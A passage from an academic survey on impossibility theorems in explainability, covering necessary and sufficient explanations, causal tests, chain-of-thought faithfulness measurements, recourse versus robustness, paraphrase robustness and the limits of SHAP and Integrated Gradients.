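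Language models rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, but the conflict also holds approximately. Suppose two sets of factors have no member in common, and each keeps the probability of the answer at 95% or more whatever happens to the other factors. Any single factor lies outside at least one of the sets, so changing it leaves that set intact and the probability at 95% or more. Changing one factor can therefore lower the probability by at most five percentage points. This limit shrinks as both sets get closer to full sufficiency, so every factor gets closer to being unnecessary.

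### Settling for a minimal explanation

One response is to replace necessity with minimality. An explanation may then cite a factor that wasn't necessary, as long as the explanation would stop being sufficient without it. In the OR case, "the professor recommended B" and "the model misread the 24%" both qualify. Nothing in the rule favours either, so choosing one is arbitrary. Citing both as a joint reason is not minimal, because either could be dropped. It would be accurate to say that either factor was enough by itself, but that is a list of explanations, and after the 11–0 vote the list would have 462 entries. (Finding even one minimal set can be expensive, which is a separate problem.)

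The arbitrariness is easy to miss in practice. *Why Not?* (Khan, 2026) presents explanations for a program that schedules satellite photographs. When the program rejects a request, the operator gets a minimal set of constraints that together make the request impossible. Khan describes these constraints as individually necessary and jointly sufficient. Each is necessary within the cited set, but if an unrelated conflict also blocks the request, removing one of the cited constraints won't make the request possible. The algorithm finds its set by testing constraints one at a time and discarding any that aren't needed to make the request impossible, so when there are several minimal sets, the order of testing can determine which one the operator sees. Khan got identical explanations when rerunning the solver with different random seeds. That consistency is useful, but if it comes from a fixed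 testing order, the choice of set is still arbitrary.

### Sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons

Researchers in formal explainability, who derive explanations from a logical description of the model, have their own names for these ideas. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation, which answers "why this prediction?" A contrastive explanation answers "why not another?" and is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed, with all others held fixed, to change the prediction. An individually necessary factor is therefore a contrastive explanation with one member.

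They proved that each kind determines the other. Every abductive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the contrastive ones, meaning that it includes at least one feature from each and would miss one if any feature were removed. Likewise, every contrastive explanation is a minimal hitting set of the abductive ones. The first relation holds because, if a set of fixed features included none from some contrastive explanation, the features in that explanation could still vary and change the prediction, so the fixed set would not be sufficient.

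The paper's running example is a decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip an item. It predicts that the user will skip long items, read short items that start a new thread, and read short follow-ups only if the user knows the author. For a short item in a new thread by a known author, the tree predicts "read", and the paper says that "short, new thread" is the only abductive explanation. However, "short, known author" is also sufficient, because the tree predicts "read" for any short item that starts a new thread or has a known author.

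| Case | Abductive | Contrastive | Individually necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 OR X2, both true | {X1}, {X2} | {X1, X2} | none |
| X1 AND X2, both true | {X1, X2} | {X1}, {X2} | X1, X2 |
| Short item, new thread, known author | {short, new}, {short, known} | {short}, {new, known} | short |

By duality, an equivalent condition for meeting both demands with yes/no features is that every contrastive explanation contains exactly one feature. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) adds that a feature appears in some abductive explanation if and only if it appears in some contrastive one. The two kinds of explanation therefore draw on the same features overall and differ only in how they group them.

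### Axioms that clash

Amgoud and Ben-Naim (2022) found a similar conflict among the ten axioms in *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability*. Their explanations cover a whole class of decisions, such as all rejections, rather than one decision. Success requires at least one reason for every class, Explainability rules out empty reasons, and Coreness allows a reason to cite only facts that hold in every case of the class. No explainer can satisfy all three of these axioms for every classifier.

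In their college admissions example, an applicant must pass the entrance exam and meet at least one of three further conditions: having applied before, having work experience, or having a good grade average. Passing the exam is a core fact about admission. Rejection has no core facts, because some rejected applicants failed the exam and others passed it but met none of the further conditions. An explainer limited to core facts can give only an empty reason for rejection, or none at all.

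Being core is a stricter requirement than being individually necessary. Someone who failed the exam but met the other conditions would have been admitted if they had passed, so the failure was necessary in their case, although it is not core to rejection. Someone who failed the exam and met none of the other conditions is an example of the OR case.

Amgoud and Ben-Naim proved that the explainer that returns every minimal sufficient reason is the only one that satisfies all ten of their axioms except Coreness. Explainers that return necessary reasons satisfy fewer of the axioms. One of them satisfies Success only because an empty reason counts as a reason, a degenerate case much like giving every defendant the base rate as a score. Satisfying nine axioms is not a strong argument for sufficient reasons, though, since a different list of axioms could give a different count.

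These results also assume that the explainer can check every possible input. Amgoud and Ben-Naim showed that reasons drawn from a sample can contradict each other, so that one applicant fits both a reason for admission and a reason for rejection. For explainers that rely on samples, *Axiomatic Characterisations of Sample-based Explainers* (2024) found exactly five minimal sets of incompatible axioms among the sets that include two basic axioms, Feasibility and Validity.

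Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, give an example where features can have more than two values. A classifier chooses an outing based on the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. On hot days it chooses the beach. It chooses the mountain if the day is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and the friend likes skiing. Otherwise it chooses the cinema.

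In one case, the day is freezing, a friend likes reading, and the decision is the cinema. Neither fact is enough alone, so the only minimal sufficient set contains both. A hot day would have changed the decision, but a mild day would not. If a fact counts as necessary when at least one different value would change the decision, the proof above still holds, and both facts were necessary. Amgoud and Cooper require every different value to change the decision, and on that definition the case has no necessary reason, not even the two facts together.

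Amgoud and Cooper prove that seven combinations of their nine axioms are impossible. One of these requires every case to have a reason, made up only of facts true of the case, whose absence always changes the decision. Apart from the seven and some simple implications between axioms, every combination is possible. The result therefore gives the exact boundary of the impossibility, as the best fairness theorems do. Amgoud and Cooper think people would prefer necessary reasons where these exist, because such reasons are shorter and fewer.

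### Is changing one thing at a time the wrong test?

Philosophers and lawyers faced the OR problem long before anyone tried to explain a classifier. Under the usual legal test of causation, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened but for that event, which is the same as individual necessity. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, discusses a standard counterexample in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's throw therefore fails the test, yet nearly everyone would say that she broke the bottle.

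Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, replied by changing the test. They allow something to be a cause even if the effect depends on it only under a contingency, meaning some change to the rest of the situation. If Billy hadn't thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw. The same reasoning seems to make Billy's throw a cause too, so they restrict which contingencies count. Halpern's later version has a simpler restriction. When we change the supposed cause, we may hold other facts at their actual values, but we may not alter them. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so if we hold that fact fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives. Taking away Billy's throw makes no difference, whichever facts we hold fixed.

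The same method settles the example of the short item. The tree tests the length, then the thread, and tests the author only if the thread is a follow-up. Here the thread was new, so the tree never tested the author. If we keep the author untested and change the thread, the tree can no longer reach "read". So the new thread was a cause, and the known author was an unused backup. Someone who sees only inputs and outputs has two equally good abductive explanations, but a record of what the tree did gives a reason to prefer the one that cites the thread. Some of the arbitrariness in choosing a minimal explanation therefore comes from ignoring the process, which is what faithfulness concerns.

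But some ties are real, as when lightning strikes a forest just as an arsonist drops a match, and either would have burned it down. Under the earlier Halpern–Pearl definitions, each is a cause because the fire would depend on it if the other were absent, as *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) explains. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* treats a version with two arsonists in the same way, so either arsonist alone explains the fire. This removes the original conflict, since a single factor can be both sufficient and a cause. But an explanation that cites only the lightning leaves out another cause, so it now fails causal completeness.

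Halpern's 2015 definition instead treats the lightning and match together as the cause, and each alone as only part of it. *What caused what?* (2017) objects that this arguably reverses the logic, because the two form a single cause when either would have been enough, but are separate causes when the fire needed both. A numerical score may be more informative here. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) applies Halpern's measure of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the total number of factors in the cause and the contingency. The lightning and match get 1/2 each. By the same formula, each supporter in the 11–0 vote gets 1/6, because six of them would have to switch to defeat the motion, and each supporter in the 6–5 vote gets 1.

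I find the case against single-change necessity convincing as far as it goes.

Its drawback is that someone has to describe the process first. Halpern and Pearl accept that what counts as a cause depends on the choice of variables, and that two closely related models of the same event can yield different causes. People can choose the variables for a bottle or a small decision tree by looking at it, but a language model's intermediate variables are largely what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

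### Redundant steps in a chain of thought

Many tests of written reasoning still change one thing at a time. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) removed single sentences from the chains of thought of 16 models and checked whether the answer changed. On film reviews, the answer changed after 88% of removals for o4-mini and 0.1% for GPT-5.4. They call reasoning like GPT-5.4's decorative.

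They concede that redundant reasoning would look decorative on this test, but they offer a rebuttal that doesn't work. They argue that if a model has k separate routes to its answer, removing one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them, so necessity is at most 1/k. From a necessity of 0.1%, they infer that GPT-5.4 would need at least 1,000 routes to classify a review, which is absurd. But an upper limit of 1/k is compatible with any lower figure, including zero. Two routes are enough to produce zero if each is sufficient and they share no steps, because removing any one step leaves the other route intact.

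Better evidence for decoration comes from another of their experiments, which compared accuracy with and without a chain of thought. On the film reviews, DeepSeek-V3.2 was about as accurate without one, so the text as a whole seems to have contributed little. By contrast, Kimi-K2.5 got 2% of school mathematics problems right when answering directly and 96% with a chain of thought, yet removing a single step changed the answer only about 1% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that the text helps through its structure rather than its content. But redundant steps would produce the same figures, and removing larger groups of steps would help to distinguish these explanations.

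Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, built a test that allows for some redundancy. They alter the numbers in a step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with those altered too, and measure how much the model's confidence in its original answer changes each time. The score is the average size of the two changes. Altering the earlier steps amounts to testing under a contingency, much as Halpern and Pearl proposed. In an idealised OR case, altering the step changes confidence by 0 when the earlier steps are intact and by 1 when they are altered, so the step scores 0.5 instead of 0.

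Even on this more generous test, over 30% of the steps that Kimi-K2.6 wrote on a mathematics benchmark scored 0.005 or less. Some of those steps may still have mattered, because the test tries only one contingency. Suppose a model works out an answer three times and goes with the majority, and all three results agree. The third calculation makes no difference when the first two are intact or when both are altered in the same way, because in either case those two form a majority. It scores zero, although it would have decided the answer if only one of the others had gone wrong.

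Long chains of thought contain a lot of repetition. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) describes an 86-step solution by DeepSeek-R1 in which a judge could recover the answer from the first step. The other 85 steps contained a dozen more derivations of the answer and doubts about what "log" meant. In a 45-step solution to a problem about number bases, by contrast, the judge could not recover the answer from any shorter portion. These figures measure what a reader can infer from the text, and a capable judge may solve an easy problem independently once the first step has restated it. But if the model did derive the answer a dozen times, a faithful record would include all of the derivations, and hardly any step in it would be necessary.

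Planted mistakes raise the same difficulty. When Lanham and colleagues changed 24% to 20% in the Huhulian chain of thought, the model carried the error forward and its answer changed. If it had instead written that the question says 24%, redone the multiplication and answered D, the answer would have survived the edit and the altered step would have failed the necessity test. Yet the original chain of thought may have described the model's method accurately, and the new one would have openly reported the correction. The model's ability to check was a backup that the original run didn't need, like Billy's rock.

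Barez and colleagues describe a model that miscalculates the long side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment. Something outside the written steps supplied the 13, so the text is an incomplete account of how the model got its answer. A test that records only whether the answer changed can't distinguish this from the open repair, so someone has to read what the model wrote after the mistake. Making the model answer immediately after the altered step, as Zhao and colleagues do, also helps because the model can't then repair the error in writing. If the answer changes only then, the model was relying on the step, and the written repair made up for its loss. If the answer still doesn't change, the model can reach it another way, either from the remaining text or through computation it never wrote down.

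## Can an explanation show what would change the answer and survive rewording?

The examples so far mostly used features that are either present or absent, such as the professor's recommendation. Inputs can also change by small amounts, and people then usually want an explanation to show them what would change the outcome, and not to look completely different for someone whose case is almost the same. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no feature attribution can do both.

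### Recourse and robustness

Recourse is a change that a person can make to get a better decision. Here an attribution gives each feature a positive score for "raise this feature" or a negative score for "lower it", and the scores form an arrow from the person's current input x. Fokkema and colleagues call an attribution recourse sensitive if moving some distance in the arrow's direction leads to an input that satisfies the user and lies within the user's reach, δ. The arrow's length doesn't matter. If several directions work, it may point in any of them, and if none works, it may be anything. This is a mild form of counterfactual sensitivity, because the explanation only has to show one workable change. Robustness here means continuity, so as two inputs get closer together, their arrows do too.

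Each property is easy to get alone. An arrow to the nearest acceptable input is always recourse sensitive, and an arrow that is the same for everybody is continuous. The theorem says that, for any reach and any threshold of satisfaction, there is a continuous model for which no attribution has both properties, provided that:

- the user's satisfaction depends only on the model's outputs before and after the change;
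- there are two output values such that going from one to the other would satisfy the user, but staying at the starting value would not;
- the possible inputs include a straight line segment longer than δ, along which the user is free to move.

These conditions exclude very little. But the theorem doesn't say that every model causes the conflict, only that some do.

The model's output in the proof forms a valley, low in the middle and high on both sides. Users near the left end of the valley can get out only by moving left, so their arrows must be negative, while users near the right end need positive arrows. Every user in the valley can get out on at least one side, so no arrow there can be zero. But an arrow that changes continuously from negative to positive must be zero somewhere in between, which is a contradiction. For inputs with many features, the proof uses the same valley along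 the line segment.

### The conflict in x squared

The function f(x) = x² has such a valley. Suppose the model accepts anyone whose f(x) is at least 1, and users can move by at most 1. (Fokkema and colleagues use this function with a required increase instead of a fixed cutoff.) A user at 0.01 can reach 1 by moving 0.99 to the right, but −1 is 1.01 away, which is too far. The arrow must therefore point right. By symmetry, a user at −0.01 needs an arrow that points left. A user at exactly zero can reach either side, so the arrow must point somewhere:

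φ(x) < 0 for −1 < x < 0, φ(0) ≠ 0, φ(x) > 0 for 0 < x < 1

If φ were continuous, its value at zero could be neither positive nor negative, so it would have to be zero. The middle condition forbids that, so φ must be discontinuous.

SmoothGrad, an attribution method that averages the model's slope over small random changes to the input, gives 2x for this function. That is continuous and points the right way for everyone except the user at zero. One failure among infinitely many users may not sound serious, but the arrows close to zero are also too short to be of much use. If every rejected user's arrow must have at least some minimum length m, then there are users as close together as we like whose arrows differ by at least 2m. (This follows from the same argument.)

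Other failures affect more people. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input. Fokkema and colleagues apply it to the bell-shaped function e^(−x²), with the baseline at the peak, for a user who wants to lower the output. The attribution is negative everywhere except at the peak, so users far out on the right who follow it would move left, which raises the output.

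Their practical example came from van Erven's attempts to get a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card. A program accepts a portrait if the squared difference in brightness between the person and the background is large enough. This is the x² function again, where x is the brightness difference. When the person and the background are equally bright, the user could get the photograph accepted by either darkening or lightening the background. Every attribution method they tried on such a picture gave all the pixels the same value. A user who followed these values would lighten or darken the whole picture, or leave it as it was, and the contrast would not change.

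### Which models escape the theorem?

Fokkema and colleagues found that a model with one feature has a continuous, recourse-sensitive attribution if and only if all users who can get a satisfactory outcome can be sorted into three groups, "go left", "go right" and "stay", that meet three conditions. Each user's group must give advice that would work for them, the left and right groups must not overlap or touch, and neither of those two may contain a point on the edge of the "stay" group. The result extends to many features if users can change only one at a time. Each feature then has a "raise" group and a "lower" group, and none of these groups may touch another.

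In the x² example, this condition means the conflict arises exactly when the reach is at least 1 and less than 2. (These limits are calculated from the theorem and are not in the paper.) In that range, some rejected users can succeed only by going left, others only by going right, and there is no gap between the two groups. With a shorter reach, users near zero have no way to succeed, which leaves a gap between the groups, and φ(x) = x works. With a reach of 2 or more, every rejected user can get to 1, so the explanation can tell everyone to go right.

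One way to avoid the impossibility is to restrict the model. If the set of accepted inputs is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, then the arrow to the nearest accepted input is both continuous and recourse sensitive. Linear classifiers meet this condition, but Fokkema and colleagues consider the restriction unworkable because adding one quadratic feature can make the set non-convex. They find it more promising to change what the explanation describes, for example by using more abstract features. "Increase the contrast" would then be correct advice for everyone with a rejected photograph.

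They also suggest giving users a set of directions instead of one. The set for the user at zero would contain both left and right, but the set for the user at 0.01 would contain only right. Sets can therefore change abruptly too, so the definition of robustness has to be weaker. Leofante and Potyka (2023), in *Promoting Counterfactual Robustness through Diversity*, proved a guarantee of this weaker kind for an explainer that lists every counterfactual whose distance is within ε of the smallest possible. If two inputs in the same class are less than ε/2 apart, each one's nearest counterfactuals also appear in the other's list. With ε at 0.1, the list for the user at 0.01 would include both −1 and 1. That makes the list more stable, but this user can't reach −1. The full list can also be extremely long or even infinite, so their practical algorithm returns a varied selection.

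An explanation could also describe the whole class of inputs that get the same decision. Amgoud and Cooper's Equivalence axiom requires inputs with the same decision to get the same explanation. "The model rejects everyone between −1 and 1" satisfies this axiom among rejected users, and each of them can work out their own options from it. The theorem does not apply directly to written explanations, because a sentence can state a rule that a single arrow can't.

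### A series of small rewordings

A similar conflict can arise in text, with a series of rewordings in place of the number line. The argument needs only the definitions and does not come from a paper. Consider three versions of one step in a chain of thought about the Huhulians:

1. Of the television owners, 24% have at least four.
2. 24% have at least four.
3. Of all Huhulians, 24% have at least four.

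Version 1 leads to answer D and version 3 to answer B. A rater who compares the versions in pairs might accept version 2 as a shorter way of writing version 1, and version 3 as a fuller way of writing version 2. If the model's answer doesn't change under any rewording this rater accepts, it is the same for versions 1 and 2, and for versions 2 and 3. It is therefore the same for versions 1 and 3, although necessity requires those two answers to differ.

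In general, let C₀, C₁, …, Cₙ be a sequence of chains of thought in which the rater accepts each one as a rewording of the one before. A model that is robust to accepted rewordings gives the same answer after C₀ as after Cₙ. If C₀ and Cₙ have opposite content and should lead to different answers, the model can't be robust and also change its answer to match the content.

The approximate version depends on the length of the series. Suppose the probability of answer B is 0.05 after C₀ and 0.95 after Cₙ. At least one of the n steps must change it by 0.9/n or more. With two steps, that is at least 0.45, a large failure of robustness. With ninety steps, each one might change the probability by only 0.01, which most people would tolerate. But the model has to give one answer, and its most likely answer must switch at some step, however long the series is.

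### Exact and graded sameness of meaning

The argument assumes that such a series exists, which is impossible if sameness of meaning is an equivalence relation. Equivalence relations are transitive, so if one text has the same meaning as a second, and the second has the same meaning as a third, then the first has the same meaning as the third. The two ends of the series would therefore share a meaning and couldn't have opposite content. If their content is opposite, at least one of the accepted rewordings must have changed the meaning, so there is no conflict.

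*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), which groups a model's answers by meaning, treats semantic equivalence as transitive in this way. The mistake in the Huhulian series is easy to find because the question makes clear that the 24% are a share of the owners. In that context, version 2 means the same as version 1 but not version 3, so a rater who had read the question should reject the step from version 2 to version 3.

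The relation also has to separate texts that say different things. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) proves that "one text is true if and only if the other is" defines an equivalence relation. But all correct arithmetic is true under the same conditions, so under this relation "0.24 × 0.3 = 0.072" would count as a rewording of "2 + 2 = 4". A model that responded the same way to both could not use its own calculations.

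Other series have no obviously wrong step. Suppose a chain of thought says that the professor is 95% likely to be right, and a rater accepts any change of up to five percentage points as the same in meaning. Eighteen rewordings can then lower the figure to 5%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* describes the same pattern for vague words like "tall". Such words are tolerant: if one applies to a case, it also applies to any nearly identical case. Yet a series of tiny differences leads from a case where the word is true to one where it is false. If sameness of meaning is exact, 95% and 94% differ in meaning, and paraphrase robustness is a weak requirement because few rewordings qualify. Anyone who keeps the tolerance has to give up the transitivity of sameness of meaning, and the conflict is real for them.

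Actual paraphrases seem to be closer to the tolerant kind. *Apples to Apples?* (2026) calls the assumption that they are semantically identical common but flawed, and prefers terms such as "near-equivalence". In *Finding Friends and Flipping Frenemies*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2020) looked for series of rewordings in about 404,000 pairs of Quora questions that people had labelled as duplicates or non-duplicates. They found 90 pairs labelled "non-duplicate" whose questions were nevertheless connected through accepted duplicates. In one such pair, one question was about which superpower you would like to have and the other was about which you would not want.

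Chen and colleagues assumed transitivity and changed all 90 labels to "duplicate". That is clearly right for some pairs, such as one whose questions differ only in the spelling of "colour", but clearly wrong for the superpowers. Quora also doesn't require duplicates to mean the same thing, only that the same answer would serve for both. Ninety is a small number, but the method could detect a bad series only if someone happened to label its two ends.

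Automatic raters can be even more tolerant. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that chains of thought reaching opposite answers to the same question were 96% as similar as those reaching the same answer. A rater relying on such a score might accept two opposite texts as equivalent in a single step. The automatic test in *Semantic Uncertainty* is also slightly "soft", so its groups can depend on the order of comparison, although the paper reports no noticeable problem in practice.

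Repeated rewording doesn't necessarily make a text drift that far. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had models paraphrase their own output for 15 rounds. The texts soon began to alternate between two similar forms, even when the researchers switched models between rounds, and the models with the strongest cycles tended to preserve the meaning best. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), which mainly used repeated translation, found that small changes accumulated, though tighter instructions reduced the drift. Neither result settles the logical question, because robustness to every accepted rewording fails if even one bad series exists, however unlikely anyone is to write it.

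### Can a better rater remove the conflict?

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied the equivalent problem for classifiers. They call a measure of similarity aligned if, for any given input, every input with the same correct label is closer to it than every input with a different one. If the measure is misaligned, then for some input a harmless change counts as larger than a change that alters the correct label. A model that is robust only to changes smaller than the harmless one may still react to it, while a model that is robust to changes that large must also ignore the one that alters the label.

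The researchers demonstrated this on handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to keep its correct answer on 87% of test images under any change below a certain size. They edited images by hand, within that size, until people saw a different digit. The model agreed with the people on only 12% of the edited images.

Tramèr and colleagues also proved that constructing an aligned measure is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with such a measure could label a new input by finding its nearest labelled neighbour. For chains of thought, a perfect rater would have to know which answer each text supports, but it is often easier to see what a text concludes than to solve the problem.

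Similar trade-offs appear in language models, although they may depend on the training method. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) trained BERT, an older language model, to ignore synonym swaps when judging whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of synonym attacks fell from 37% to 11%, but the success rate of antonym attacks, which change the meaning, rose from 57% to 63%. When they trained it on both kinds of swap, the rates were 26% for synonyms and 34% for antonyms. The synonym rate was higher than after the one-sided training, but both rates were lower than with ordinary training, so training on only one kind of change caused much of the harm. For chains of thought, *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) found that training models to respond to planted mistakes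 lowered their paraphrase scores in 8 of 12 cases.

Weakening the requirement also helps. Lanham and colleagues compared the effect of each reworded chain of thought with that of the original, but did not reword the rewordings. A model can pass that test for every text it writes and still respond to content, as long as no text is accepted as a rewording of two originals that should lead to different answers. A careless rater would accept Version 2 of the Huhulian step as a rewording of two such originals, but a rater who had read the question would not.

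### Rewording the prompt or the chain of thought

A series of rewordings can also connect two prompts with different correct answers. A model that gave the same answer after every rewording would get at least one of the two prompts wrong. This is a conflict between robustness and accuracy, and a chain of thought could still faithfully explain how the model went wrong. A series of rewordings of the chain of thought threatens faithfulness more directly, because it brings paraphrase robustness into conflict with necessity.

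The path that Jia and colleagues describe, from prompt to chain of thought to answer (P → C → A), connects the two cases. Suppose the prompt affects the answer only through the chain of thought, and the answer doesn't depend on how the chain of thought is worded. Rewording the prompt can then change the answer only by changing the content of the chain of thought. So if a model without random sampling gives different answers to two versions of a question, comparing the two chains of thought can help. If their content differs, a reader can see where the reasoning diverged, though perhaps not why. If their content is the same, it doesn't account for the different answers, and either the prompt affected the answer directly or the model responded to the wording of its own reasoning.

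### Should an explanation be more stable than the model?

Many models respond to the wording of a prompt. *Same Question, Different Answers* tested 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, with random sampling turned off. Paraphrasing the questions usually changed average accuracy by no more than five percentage points, but models gave conflicting answers to different versions of up to 47% of questions, depending on the model and the benchmark. The researchers filtered the paraphrases with two automatic checks, and people who reviewed about 1,250 pairs agreed with the checks on 92–98% of them. That is a good rate for a single rewording, but if each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the meaning, a series of twenty would have a 64% chance of including at least one change.

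Suppose a model answers D when the question is worded "at least four" and B when it is worded "four or more". The wording affected the answer, so an explanation that was identical in both cases would leave out a cause. Causal completeness and counterfactual sensitivity both require the explanation to change. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) makes the same point about feature attributions, which may have to change quickly to be faithful to a model whose output changes quickly. Stability alone is also too easy to achieve. *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (2019) notes that an explainer that gives the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable, however wrong it is.

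*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust explanations should help to uncover faithful ones, because without robustness several explanations of the same behaviour can compete. This is convincing when the instability comes from the explanation method. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) offers a way to tell whether it does. It proves that when an attribution is much more sensitive to small input changes than the model is, the difference in sensitivity sets a minimum for the attribution's error at the worst nearby input. An unstable explanation of a stable model must therefore be inaccurate somewhere. Averaging explanations over nearby inputs can sometimes make them both more stable and more faithful.

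In the x² example, the model's output is 0.0001 at both −0.01 and 0.01, yet the correct arrows point in opposite directions because the effect of a move changes abruptly between these points. Moving right by 1 takes the user at 0.01 to 1.01, which the model accepts, but takes the user at −0.01 to 0.99, which it rejects. A faithful counterfactual explanation should be as stable as the facts about what would change the decision, which can be much less stable than the decision itself.

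Written explanations can also change when the model's behaviour does not. *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, a 2025 paper on coding models, gradually altered programming prompts, first hiding the function's name and then replacing ordinary words with jargon. The models' written rationales changed, but more than half of the most heavily changed ones accompanied code that still passed the original tests. The paper calls these changes "narrative noise". That label may be premature, because two different methods can pass the same tests, and the similarity score the paper used also registers differences in style. A closer check would compare each rationale with its code to see whether the new description fits what the program does.

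## Can an explanation that adds up to the output predict what would have happened otherwise?

A theorem shows that what-if inferences from SHAP and Integrated Gradients, the two best-known methods with additive completeness, can be no better than guesses. People will tend to make such inferences because the scores seem to account for the whole output. If the professor's recommendation has a score of 0.45, for example, they would expect removing it to lower the probability of answer B by about 0.45. Unlike the recourse theorem, this theorem doesn't require explanations to be continuous.

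### How SHAP and Integrated Gradients add up

SHAP (short for Shapley additive explanations) uses a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Take two features of the hinted question, the professor's recommendation and the figure of 24%. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 0.2 with neither, 0.7 with the recommendation alone, 0.5 with the figure alone and 0.9 with both. If we add the recommendation first, it contributes 0.5 and the figure then contributes 0.2. In the other order, the figure contributes 0.3 and the recommendation 0.4. SHAP averages over the orders, so the recommendation gets 0.45 and the figure gets 0.25. With d features, the score of feature j is

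Φⱼ = Σ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! × [v(J ∪ j) − v(J)]

where the sum runs over every set J of other features, and v(J) is the model's output when only the features in J keep their actual values. In the widely used version that appears in Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, the remaining features take random values from the data and v averages over them. The scores are additively complete because, in any order, the contributions take the output all the way from 0.2 to 0.9.

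Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and adds up the slopes of the model F along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the fraction of the distance covered. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′).

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule can disagree. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives the first number a score of 1 and the second a score of 0, while the Shapley rule gives each 1/2. The second number's score of 0 is consistent with the fact that lowering it from 3 to 2 would change nothing, but not with the fact that lowering it to 0 would take the output from 1 to 0.

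Both methods are also linear, meaning that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. The theorem needs only a special case of this. When the output is a sum of functions that each depend on a single feature, each feature's score must be the one it would get if its function were the whole model. Both methods meet this condition because SHAP uses differences in output, Integrated Gradients uses slopes, and both quantities add when functions are added.

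### One score, three kinds of behaviour

With a single feature, additive completeness leaves a method no choice. The score has to be f(x) − f(x′). Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1, and consider three models with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1:

- The first is f(x) = x, which is rising at 1.
- The second rises to 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls in a straight line through 1 at x = 1.
- The third reaches 1 at x = 0.5 and stays there.

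All three get a score of 1. If x increases to 1.1, the first model's output rises to 1.1, the second's falls to 0.8, and the third's doesn't change. The score shows what would happen if x returned to its baseline value, but not which way the output would move after a small change.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that this problem is general. They treat the user as someone running a hypothesis test. The user sees only the scores and has to decide whether the model has some property near the input, such as an output that rises with a certain feature. Sensitivity is the probability that the user says yes when the model has the property (it is unrelated to counterfactual sensitivity). Specificity is the probability that the user says no when the model lacks it. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. Someone who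 ignores the scores and says yes 30% of the time at random has a sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.7. The theorem is that, with complete and linear scores, no user can beat this total:

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

The proof uses two models that have the same scores, only one of which has the property. Because the scores are identical, the user says yes to both with the same probability q. Sensitivity is then at most q and specificity at most 1 − q, so their sum is at most 1.

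We can find such a pair among models that are sums of one-feature functions. Linearity makes each feature's score depend only on its own function, and completeness makes that score equal the function's value at the input minus its average over the baseline. If we keep the function fixed near the input and change it further away, we can shift that average to give the score any value we like, so any local behaviour can occur with any score.

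This works under two assumptions. The first is that the class of models is rich enough to combine the local behaviours with whatever is needed elsewhere. Piecewise-linear functions and neural networks can do this. A linear model can't, because its slope is the same everywhere, and dividing its score by x − x′ gives that slope exactly. The second assumption is that the baseline depends on inputs outside the neighbourhood the user asks about. Otherwise, the score could not be adjusted without changing the local behaviour.

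Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to recourse and to spurious features, where the user wants to know whether the model relies on a feature it shouldn't. In the one-feature example, the third model's output doesn't change when x changes slightly, but x still gets a score of 1. If a model had f(0) = f(1) = 0, x would get a score of 0, however steep the model was at x = 1.

Sensitivity and specificity are measured in the worst case, so the theorem doesn't show how the scores perform on the models people actually train. A user who knows something about the model may also do better than guessing.

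### Completeness and linearity are compatible

The impossibility theorem assumes completeness and linearity and shows that scores with both properties can fail to reveal local behaviour. The theorem would be vacuous if the two properties were incompatible, but SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* also cites a theorem that picks out a family of methods by requiring both properties, along with two other axioms. Caraker and colleagues therefore misreport the impossibility theorem when they write in their introduction that it proves that "completeness and linearity cannot coexist".

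Other axioms are incompatible. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that scores can't always satisfy completeness without a baseline, which requires them to sum to the output itself, if features that make no difference must score zero. If a model always outputs 5, no feature makes a difference, so the scores sum to 0 instead of the required 5.

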